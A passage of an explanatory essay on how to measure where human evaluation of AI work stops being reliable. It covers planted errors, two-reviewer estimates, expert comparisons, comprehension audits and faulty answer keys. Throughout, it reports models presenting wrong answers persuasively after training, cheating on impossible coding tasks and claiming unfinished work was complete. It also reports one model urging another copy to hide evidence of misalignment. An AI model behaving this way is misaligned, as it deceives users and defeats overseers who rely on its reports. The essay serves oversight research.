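| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

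The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change comes from how it presented its wrong answers. For the reading model trained on task verdicts, people choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. Evaluators did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When the researchers trained models on the known correct answers instead of a proxy, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they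 were wrong. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were convincing. The programming model stopped making the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. It also wrote more tangled programs with fewer separate parts, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. Its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas before training they usually failed the first one.

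The study shows that people can miss more of a model's failures after it has had ordinary training, but not that those failures were impossible to detect. The researchers knew which reading answers were wrong because three to five people had worked out the right ones without a time limit, and which programs were wrong because they had a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. A bigger review budget might have caught many of the mistakes, but the researchers did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, so we don't know how many.

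The results may not apply in the same way to current products. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The programming reward was also based on the two easiest tests, which encourages programs that pass only easy tests. The reading results are harder to dismiss because of the reward used, since those reward models learned from real human preferences and verdicts.

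In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, and a detector that read the model's internal activity identified those programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. Success in detecting deliberately planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch faults that arise in normal training.

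### Unfinished work that looks finished

Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt described a similar problem in much larger models doing real work, which oversell what they have done. He had mainly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his experience, such models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check.

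Greenblatt gives the example of asking Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several jobs at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests all passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an additive approach that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it told him it had not.

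Other cases followed the same pattern. A model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. In another project, Greenblatt asked a model to combine the results of several parallel attempts, and it did not point out that one of them had got its high score by blatantly cheating. It told him as soon as he asked about cheating, but by then he had already spent time building on the result.

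Greenblatt noticed that models tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it was not immediately obvious whether they had finished. He guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out steps that might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. This is the same selection effect, with omissions instead of invented evidence. He thinks the models have picked up a loose collection of habits that scored well in training, and that these add up to something like seeking the appearance of success. He does not think they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work.

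His evidence has clear limits, most of which he acknowledges. He relies mainly on his own experience. He also often gives models very difficult tasks outside standard software engineering and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He says this probably makes the problems more common or easier to see, and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should run into them less. On some kinds of task he saw cheating in well over half of the attempts, but he does not know how widely that applies. He has no comparison of the same model before and after training, so his explanation of the cause is a guess.

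Greenblatt did eventually find the failures he describes. He complains that a project would seem to be going well until he later discovered how little the model had done. A less careful user, or one with no reason to recheck the work, might never have found out.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues cite rates of cheating on impossible coding tasks that come from system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model. Anthropic runs its version of the test twice, the second time with an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a post on dev.to, reproduces the results for five models.

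| Model | Cheated by default | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The default cheating rate did not change across three versions of Opus. The instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7 than on 4.6, which suggests that the newer model follows such instructions better but is no less likely to cheat without them. However, the differences between models may not mean much. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 attempts. In that case, Mythos Preview cheated by default in only three fewer attempts than Opus 4.7.

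Telling a model not to cheat does not always help. According to notes titled *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic also tested models on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

The 29% rate of false claims to have finished, reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, comes from a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests for covert actions, and no evidence that the model posed a substantially greater risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier ones.

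These rates depend heavily on definitions. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut GPT-5's rate on the Impossible Coding Task from 57% to 2.1%. Anthropic's 45% and OpenAI's 29% shouldn't be compared either, because the first counts attempts to cheat a test and the second counts false reports of success.

The published figures for some newer models measure something different. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated audit. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it detected attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is encouraging for everyday use, but it does not show that the rate on impossible tasks has fallen from 45%, because most everyday tasks are possible and the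 figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, cheated so often that its ability was hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives METR's estimate as either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. If METR had missed the cheating and counted those results as successes, it would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

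METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating through its own monitoring and being open about it, and there is good reason to find this reassuring. But METR (2026) also warns that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that testing a model just before release cannot show whether the monitoring still works, because checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

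Training can select for hidden failures, and so can developers when they choose which training methods to keep. Greenblatt points out that companies keep the methods that produce better-behaved models in normal use. Such a method might have taught the model to do the work honestly, or to cheat only when users would not notice. If the company cannot tell the difference, it will keep the method in either case.

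A drop in one warning sign can therefore be hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention being tested. It may have noticed fewer of the tests, or it could have noticed them without writing that down. OpenAI cautions in its system card against assuming that the drop is good news.

### Could this be a lack of skill that companies will fix?

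Some of these failures may come from limited ability rather than misalignment. Greenblatt acknowledges that in many of his examples he cannot tell how much each contributes. He found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, and he attributes most of this improvement to the newer model's ability to process five times as much text at once. If he is right, an ordinary technical advance fixed much of a problem that had looked like laziness.

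Companies already fix the failures that customers notice, as Wentworth pointed out. An AI company that wants its models to help build better ones also needs to trust what those models report. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can learn from repeated failures. He does not expect any new model to be so far ahead of the others that one failure would be decisive.

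Limited skill alone does not explain the evidence very well, though. If an instruction cuts cheating from 45% to 12.5%, the model was capable of not cheating in most of those cases. And if a model discloses unfinished work as soon as someone asks, it already had the information it needed to write an honest report. Some of the cheating might come from models misjudging what users want and assuming that passing the tests matters more than anything else, but that is a less plausible reason for not telling a user that a script had failed.

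Companies may well fix these particular problems anyway. Greenblatt put the chance at about 70% that, in the year to April 2027, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a chance of about 45% that it would almost completely disappear in that time. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the newer models as his were for the older ones.

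He is much less hopeful about tasks where experts often disagree, automatic tests are useless and judging the work is not much easier than doing it. He thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist there. Commercial pressure to fix bad work depends on someone noticing that it is bad. A customer will complain about software that crashes, but may never find out that a long report on AI risk skipped the hardest question. If customers reward the report that looks more complete, competition could make the problem worse.

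Whether fixing the visible failures also fixes the hidden ones depends on how companies do it. Greenblatt considers several possibilities. Companies might collect better training data for work that helps them build more capable AI, or rely on measures that are easy to check, but neither would do much about the hidden failures. Better supervision might help on tasks where experts mostly agree. The most hopeful possibility is that companies find a general way to make good behaviour on tasks people can check carry over to tasks they cannot. He thinks this would probably solve most or all of the problem, provided the models were not scheming. Confirming that it had worked would still require a way to measure how well models do on the tasks people cannot check.

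## How could anyone tell where human evaluation stops working?

Finding the evaluation threshold means measuring how well people check, and each measurement holds for one kind of task, one kind of evaluator and one review budget. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program written by a model. On problems the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the students rejected about 70% of the wrong programs it wrote before the training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards. Professional programmers with a whole afternoon might have caught far more.

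The detection rate is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. A test also has to include good outputs, to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that reviewers reject. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. If they catch 90% of the bad outputs, only about 1% of the work they approve is bad. That share rises to 8% if they catch 30%, and to 10% if they catch 10%, the same as if nobody had checked. Approval carries no information once the detection rate has fallen to the false-alarm rate. The evaluation threshold lies above that point, depending on how much bad work the developers can accept.

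Reviewers can catch fewer faults when they have less time per item. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Nobody could have learned this from the office's own files, which record only the faults that examiners noticed. Measuring a detection rate requires another way to identify the faults.

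### Planting known errors

Researchers can test how well people find errors by planting some in the work they review. Leike proposed this to test AI assistance, and it works for unaided reviewers too. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points for chance. That rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose the same reviewers also found 30 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the work contained about 50 real errors (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 are still in it. To look for the point where human evaluation stops working, researchers would repeat the test on harder work, or with less time, and see how quickly the detection rate falls.

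The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. People have to know that something is an error to plant it, so the test leaves out mistakes that nobody yet understands. The errors people think to plant also differ from those that remain after training on human ratings, which are the ones raters overlook.

Researchers can make tests more realistic by reusing failures that were discovered late, such as a bug that passed review and then caused an outage. They can also tell a model to sabotage an experiment and see whether anyone notices. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes one such proposal, called oversight red-teaming, which would test the oversight systems a company actually uses.

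How often errors occur also affects how well people catch them. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a bag. In one artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Training does not eliminate the problem, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

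A test that plants errors in half the documents will therefore probably make reviewers look better than they are. Planting errors at a realistic rate avoids this but takes far more work. If one output in 200 is bad, a test with 100 planted errors needs 20,000 outputs. Real targets can be even rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

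Some of these misses happen because people readily say that nothing is there, not because they can't see the target. That matters for locating the threshold, because it should be easier to change people's habits than to give them knowledge they lack. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes meant to break this habit, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but only one helped. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, so at least some of the gain probably came from people reporting targets more freely.

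All these experiments used images, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a task like reading a proof for an afternoon. Still, there is good reason to trust a bad result from planted errors more than a good one. Reviewers who miss half of the errors that a colleague invented and planted in large numbers will probably do no better in ordinary use, while reviewers who catch 95% could still catch a much smaller share of rarer and stranger errors.

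### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have missed without anyone planting any. They check the same work separately and then compare lists. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If that reviewer catches 60% of all the errors, the 30 on the second list are 60% of the total:

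estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together they have found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the work also contains 100 errors that neither reviewer could recognise. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 150. The reviewers think they have found 92% of the errors when they have found 31%.

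The estimate can be badly wrong even if reviewers are capable of catching every error. Suppose a piece of work has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, two reviewers will find 45 errors each, with 32 or 33 in common, most of them easy. The formula then gives about 62 errors instead of 100. If one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the code, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

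The method also requires people to agree on what counts as an error. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard that can be. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers each read the argument alone and noted their concerns before working on it together, which is how the two-reviewer method would begin.

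One concern the reviewers published was that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires great skill at concealment. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any concealment. But an accident caused by people may not refute a claim about what a misaligned AI system would need to do, so reasonable experts could disagree about whether the reviewers had found an error. If they can't settle the disagreement, they don't know whether to count the objection as an error, and two reviewers who made the same mistaken objection would count it as a confirmed one. The formula therefore suits crisp tasks much better than fuzzy ones that are hard to supervise.

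### Comparing experts with non-experts

Another approach is to test people on work that is too hard for them but that someone else can still check. Samuel Bowman and colleagues proposed this in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). No AI system broadly exceeded human ability at the time, so they could not directly study how people would supervise one. They suggested using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the day fail. The non-specialists would try to answer well with a model's help, and the specialists would check whether they had succeeded. Researchers often call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between its supervisors' and the experts'.

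Bowman and colleagues tried the design on two sets of questions, one drawn from exams in many subjects and one about long passages that people had limited time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. Researchers can also use the design to locate an evaluation threshold by looking at how people do without help. They can see where that group of evaluators fails, and the experts can confirm the failure.

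In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could use the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on a question.

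Those people were probably near or past their evaluation threshold. But they had to find the answers themselves, and judging an answer that comes with an explanation may be easier, or harder if the explanation is persuasive and wrong. A better test of evaluation would give both groups a mixture of good and bad explanations and measure how often they approved each kind.

Sandwiching cannot show where the experts themselves fail, because nobody is left to mark their answers. Researchers could instead try to extrapolate by giving the same work to beginners, students and specialists, and measuring how quickly each group's detection of errors falls as the work gets further beyond its ability. If the decline were similar in all three groups, researchers could reasonably expect a similar decline among experts who supervise a more capable AI system. The prediction could fail, however, because other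 people already understand the material that defeats a student. If AI mistakes are as unlike human ones as Bowkis and colleagues expect, studying students might also teach researchers little about how well experts would detect them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also write the answer keys for tests of AI systems, and recent audits have found many errors in those keys. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right, but it wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. It released the corrected set on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath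 Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of the set.

Mathematics is about as clearly defined as a task can be, but these problems, written by specialists, still had serious faults. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%.

As models improve, a disagreement with the answer key is more likely to mean that the key is wrong, even if the key stays the same. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong and a model gets 40% of the problems wrong. When the model and the key disagree and one of them is right, the model is right only about 7% of the time, so a marker can safely assume that the model has made a mistake. If the model gets only 5% wrong, it is right in half of those disagreements, and the marker has to investigate every one. If the share of disagreements in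 which the model is right keeps rising, that is a sign that the model is approaching the accuracy of the people who wrote the key.

OpenAI had similar trouble with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, in which automated tests decide whether a model's solution works. People reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found significant flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the set was faulty even after human review.

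Reviewing the tasks that a strong model keeps failing is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict. It would not find tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those even when its code is bad, and so looks better than it is.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that tasks taken from real projects could be too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier, separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Some of these accepted a solution only if it used exactly the same class names as the original programmers. If both auditors published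 their lists and agreed on what "broken" meant, anyone could use the overlap to estimate how many faulty tasks both had missed.

A faulty answer key shows that the people who wrote and checked it had reached their limit in the time they had, but it does not show that nobody could do better. Epoch corrected most of the faulty problems it found, so people could still tell which answers were correct with more effort and some help from AI. The more serious sign would be a growing number of disputes that specialists could not settle, or could settle only by trusting another model's answer. There would then be no ground truth to measure anyone against.

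### Testing whether people understand the work

People are poor judges of whether they can still follow an AI system's work, so asking reviewers is not a reliable test. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material was only weakly related to how much they had understood. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a study of people solving problems with AI available. Their accuracy was 90% to 100% on simple problems but only 47% to 50% on complex ones, where there was a gap of 32 percentage points between their confidence in their checking and how well they did.

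In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose testing people's understanding directly. They define the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI in a particular role. The person must be able to find faults in an output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. People would take the tests without AI assistance. A software engineer might diagnose a deliberately inserted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart containing errors.

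Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the minimum. AI assistance fills the gaps in people's knowledge during routine work, so everything seems fine until something unusual happens and they have to work out what went wrong. This is a plausible explanation of why people might discover the problem suddenly, but their understanding could have been declining gradually for years. The difference matters because regular tests could catch a gradual decline. Lin and colleagues offer no measurements that would show whether the decline is sudden or gradual.

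There is some evidence that using AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to what they approve. If they are right, the evaluation threshold can move towards easier work even when the AI system stays the same, and a measurement made last year may now overstate what people can evaluate.

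In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues turned the idea of a minimum level of understanding into a detailed procedure for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. An outside auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it in advance. The people responsible are then called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, where they have to explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display information but not to answer. At least one of them has to understand each important part. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

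A fictional example in the paper shows what an audit could find. A team has built a system, mostly from AI-written code, that runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the best result. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead gives unfinished runs the median score of the completed ones. An unfinished run could therefore rank first, and nobody knows whether one has. People have reviewed every change to the code, and all the usual indicators show no problems.

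Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company would need. If auditors choose work at random and a fraction f of it would fail, the chance of at least one failure in n audits is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work should fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% should fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure they audit. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would give about a 90% chance when a quarter of the work should fail.

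A team can pass an audit even if its work is wrong. In the paper's other fictional case, an engineer has discarded an odd test result and cannot justify doing so. The team still passes, because the engineer understands what happened and can see the weakness once the auditor asks about it. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately designed the audit to measure only understanding, so a company could pass every audit without learning its detection rate.

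No company has tried these audits yet. The proposed trial of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company staff's time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the trial found no problems, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Planting known cases would help here too. The auditors could question some people who had studied a project only briefly, without being told which ones, and see whether those people failed.

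Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They studied AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review one another's changes. In early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, people other than the author reviewed nearly 80% of changes. By mid-2026, people still reviewed nearly 80% of changes with no detectable sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines on those changes had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate had fallen to 36%.

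Over the same period, the code submitted by the typical regular contributor rose from about 6,000 lines a quarter to nearly 18,000. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the comment rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The comment and code figures cover different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the fall could come from reviewers spreading the same effort over more code. The figures also include automatically generated files, which need few comments, and exclude comments by AI reviewers. Because a fall in comments does not show how many errors people now miss, the figures are a reason to test the reviewers.

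### Which methods could give a warning in time?

Planted errors are the best candidate for an early warning. Researchers can use them before a system is deployed and make them harder to find in steps, so they may see the detection rate fall while it is still well above the false-alarm rate. They can also test each new model's style of work on the same reviewers. If the planted errors are rare and come from real failures, a falling detection rate would be strong evidence that human evaluation is close to failing, while a steady rate would be weaker evidence that it is not.

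By comparing experts with non-experts, a company can find out that its ordinary reviewers can no longer evaluate the outputs while specialists are still able to take over. It can only extrapolate from that comparison to estimate where the specialists themselves would fail.

Comprehension audits might warn even earlier than planted errors, because people could stop understanding a project some time before they approve something harmful. They rank third for now because nobody has shown that a poor audit result predicts missed errors. A company could test this by giving teams planted errors right after an audit. If the teams that did badly on the audit also missed more errors, audits should rank higher.

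The two-reviewer estimate works on real errors and is useful while reviewers can detect most of them. A sudden drop in the overlap between the errors good reviewers find would be worth taking seriously. But the estimate stays reassuring as more errors become impossible for either reviewer to detect, so it would probably fail to reveal the most important change.

Faulty answer keys come last because people usually discover them after relying on them. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before it stopped recommending the benchmark. During that time, the company tracked progress in automated programming as part of the framework it uses to decide which safeguards its models need.

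## Is that point sharper or easier to locate than a capability threshold?

Developers already tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, so an evaluation threshold is worth using only if it is better in some way. People often want a threshold to be sharp, which can mean that the change is abrupt, the definition is clear, or the crossing is easy to notice. These properties don't always occur together. For example, people legally become adults on an exact date without changing abruptly that day, and an underground pipe can burst suddenly but leak for a month before anyone notices.

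Researchers have mostly studied capability thresholds and human review separately, so the following comparison is an inference from both sets of evidence, not a published result.

### Is the change abrupt?

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tests on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply. The climb could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, a developer could test one model, find no sign of the ability, and be unprepared when the next model had it.

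Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
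|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the model had suddenly learned arithmetic, when it had been improving all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many jumps turned into smooth curves. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under just two scoring rules.

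So developers who track partial progress may be able to see a jump coming. The jump can still matter in practice, because a cyberattack that is 90% right usually fails. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its safety assessment.

Similar arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, and a reviewer has a 99% chance of understanding each one well enough to spot an error in it. The reviewer then has a 99% chance of catching a single error, but only about a 60% chance of understanding every step. If a harder argument lowers the chance for each step to 90%, the reviewer will still catch a single error 90% of the time, but will understand the whole argument only about once in 200 attempts. People could therefore lose the ability to vouch for a whole piece of work long before they lose the ability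 to find errors in it.

The evaluation threshold is not clearly sharper than a capability threshold, because there is no good evidence that either kind is abrupt by nature. Both can look abrupt because developers release models one at a time, so a company may go from well below a threshold to well above it in a single step. A company could also cross the evaluation threshold suddenly by halving the time its reviewers have for each output.

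### Is the definition clear?

OpenAI's definition of a Critical level of cyber ability is fairly concrete. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Experts could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be.

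Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Nobody can safely test either directly, because complete proof that a model can help someone make a weapon would require making the weapon. Anthropic has to rely on proxies and judge how much they show. It revised its threshold for novel weapons before its August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more mathematical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised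 Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a large speed-up before full automation, which the doubling test covers.

A doubling is hard to measure exactly because part of the baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The result also depends heavily on the measure used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

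Even a clear threshold is of little use if nobody knows what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic used to promise to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because its competitors would not stop.

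Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. A forecaster said that making a red line more concrete also makes it "more decoupled" from the danger it stands for. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach the score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it.

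Others doubted that anyone could verify whether companies were obeying the rules. One pointed out that a red line could block useful work if set too early or be useless if set too late. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research has been automated. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are more useful for the arguments than for the number of people on each side.

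An evaluation threshold can be more precise than a capability threshold. For example, a company could require its security engineers to catch at least 60% of realistic planted flaws, given four hours per program, and to wrongly reject no more than 10% of sound programs. Two independent auditors who ran that test would probably agree on the result.

But the threshold is precise because it is very narrow. A company with ten kinds of task, three groups of reviewers and three review budgets would have 90 thresholds to measure, and it would have to check them again when a new model made different kinds of mistakes. It would also have to decide whether reviewers could use AI during the test, which could change the result completely. A company that wanted to keep going could publicise the results that suited it. The forecaster's objection applies here too, because planted flaws are a proxy for the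 real ones.

Evaluation thresholds capture something that capability scores leave out. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, so a hospital could accept some verdicts automatically and send the others to a clinician. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, clinicians would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

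The two systems had almost the same ability but needed very different amounts of checking. The amount depended on how well the hospital could tell which verdicts were likely to be wrong. The study does not locate an evaluation threshold, because it did not measure whether the clinicians could still judge each system's work. It does show that a developer cannot work out from a system's accuracy alone how much oversight it needs.

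An evaluation threshold is clearer than most capability thresholds if it specifies the task, the group of reviewers and the budget. Without those details, "the point where human evaluation fails" is less clear than any threshold developers use now.

### Do reviewers run out of understanding or time?

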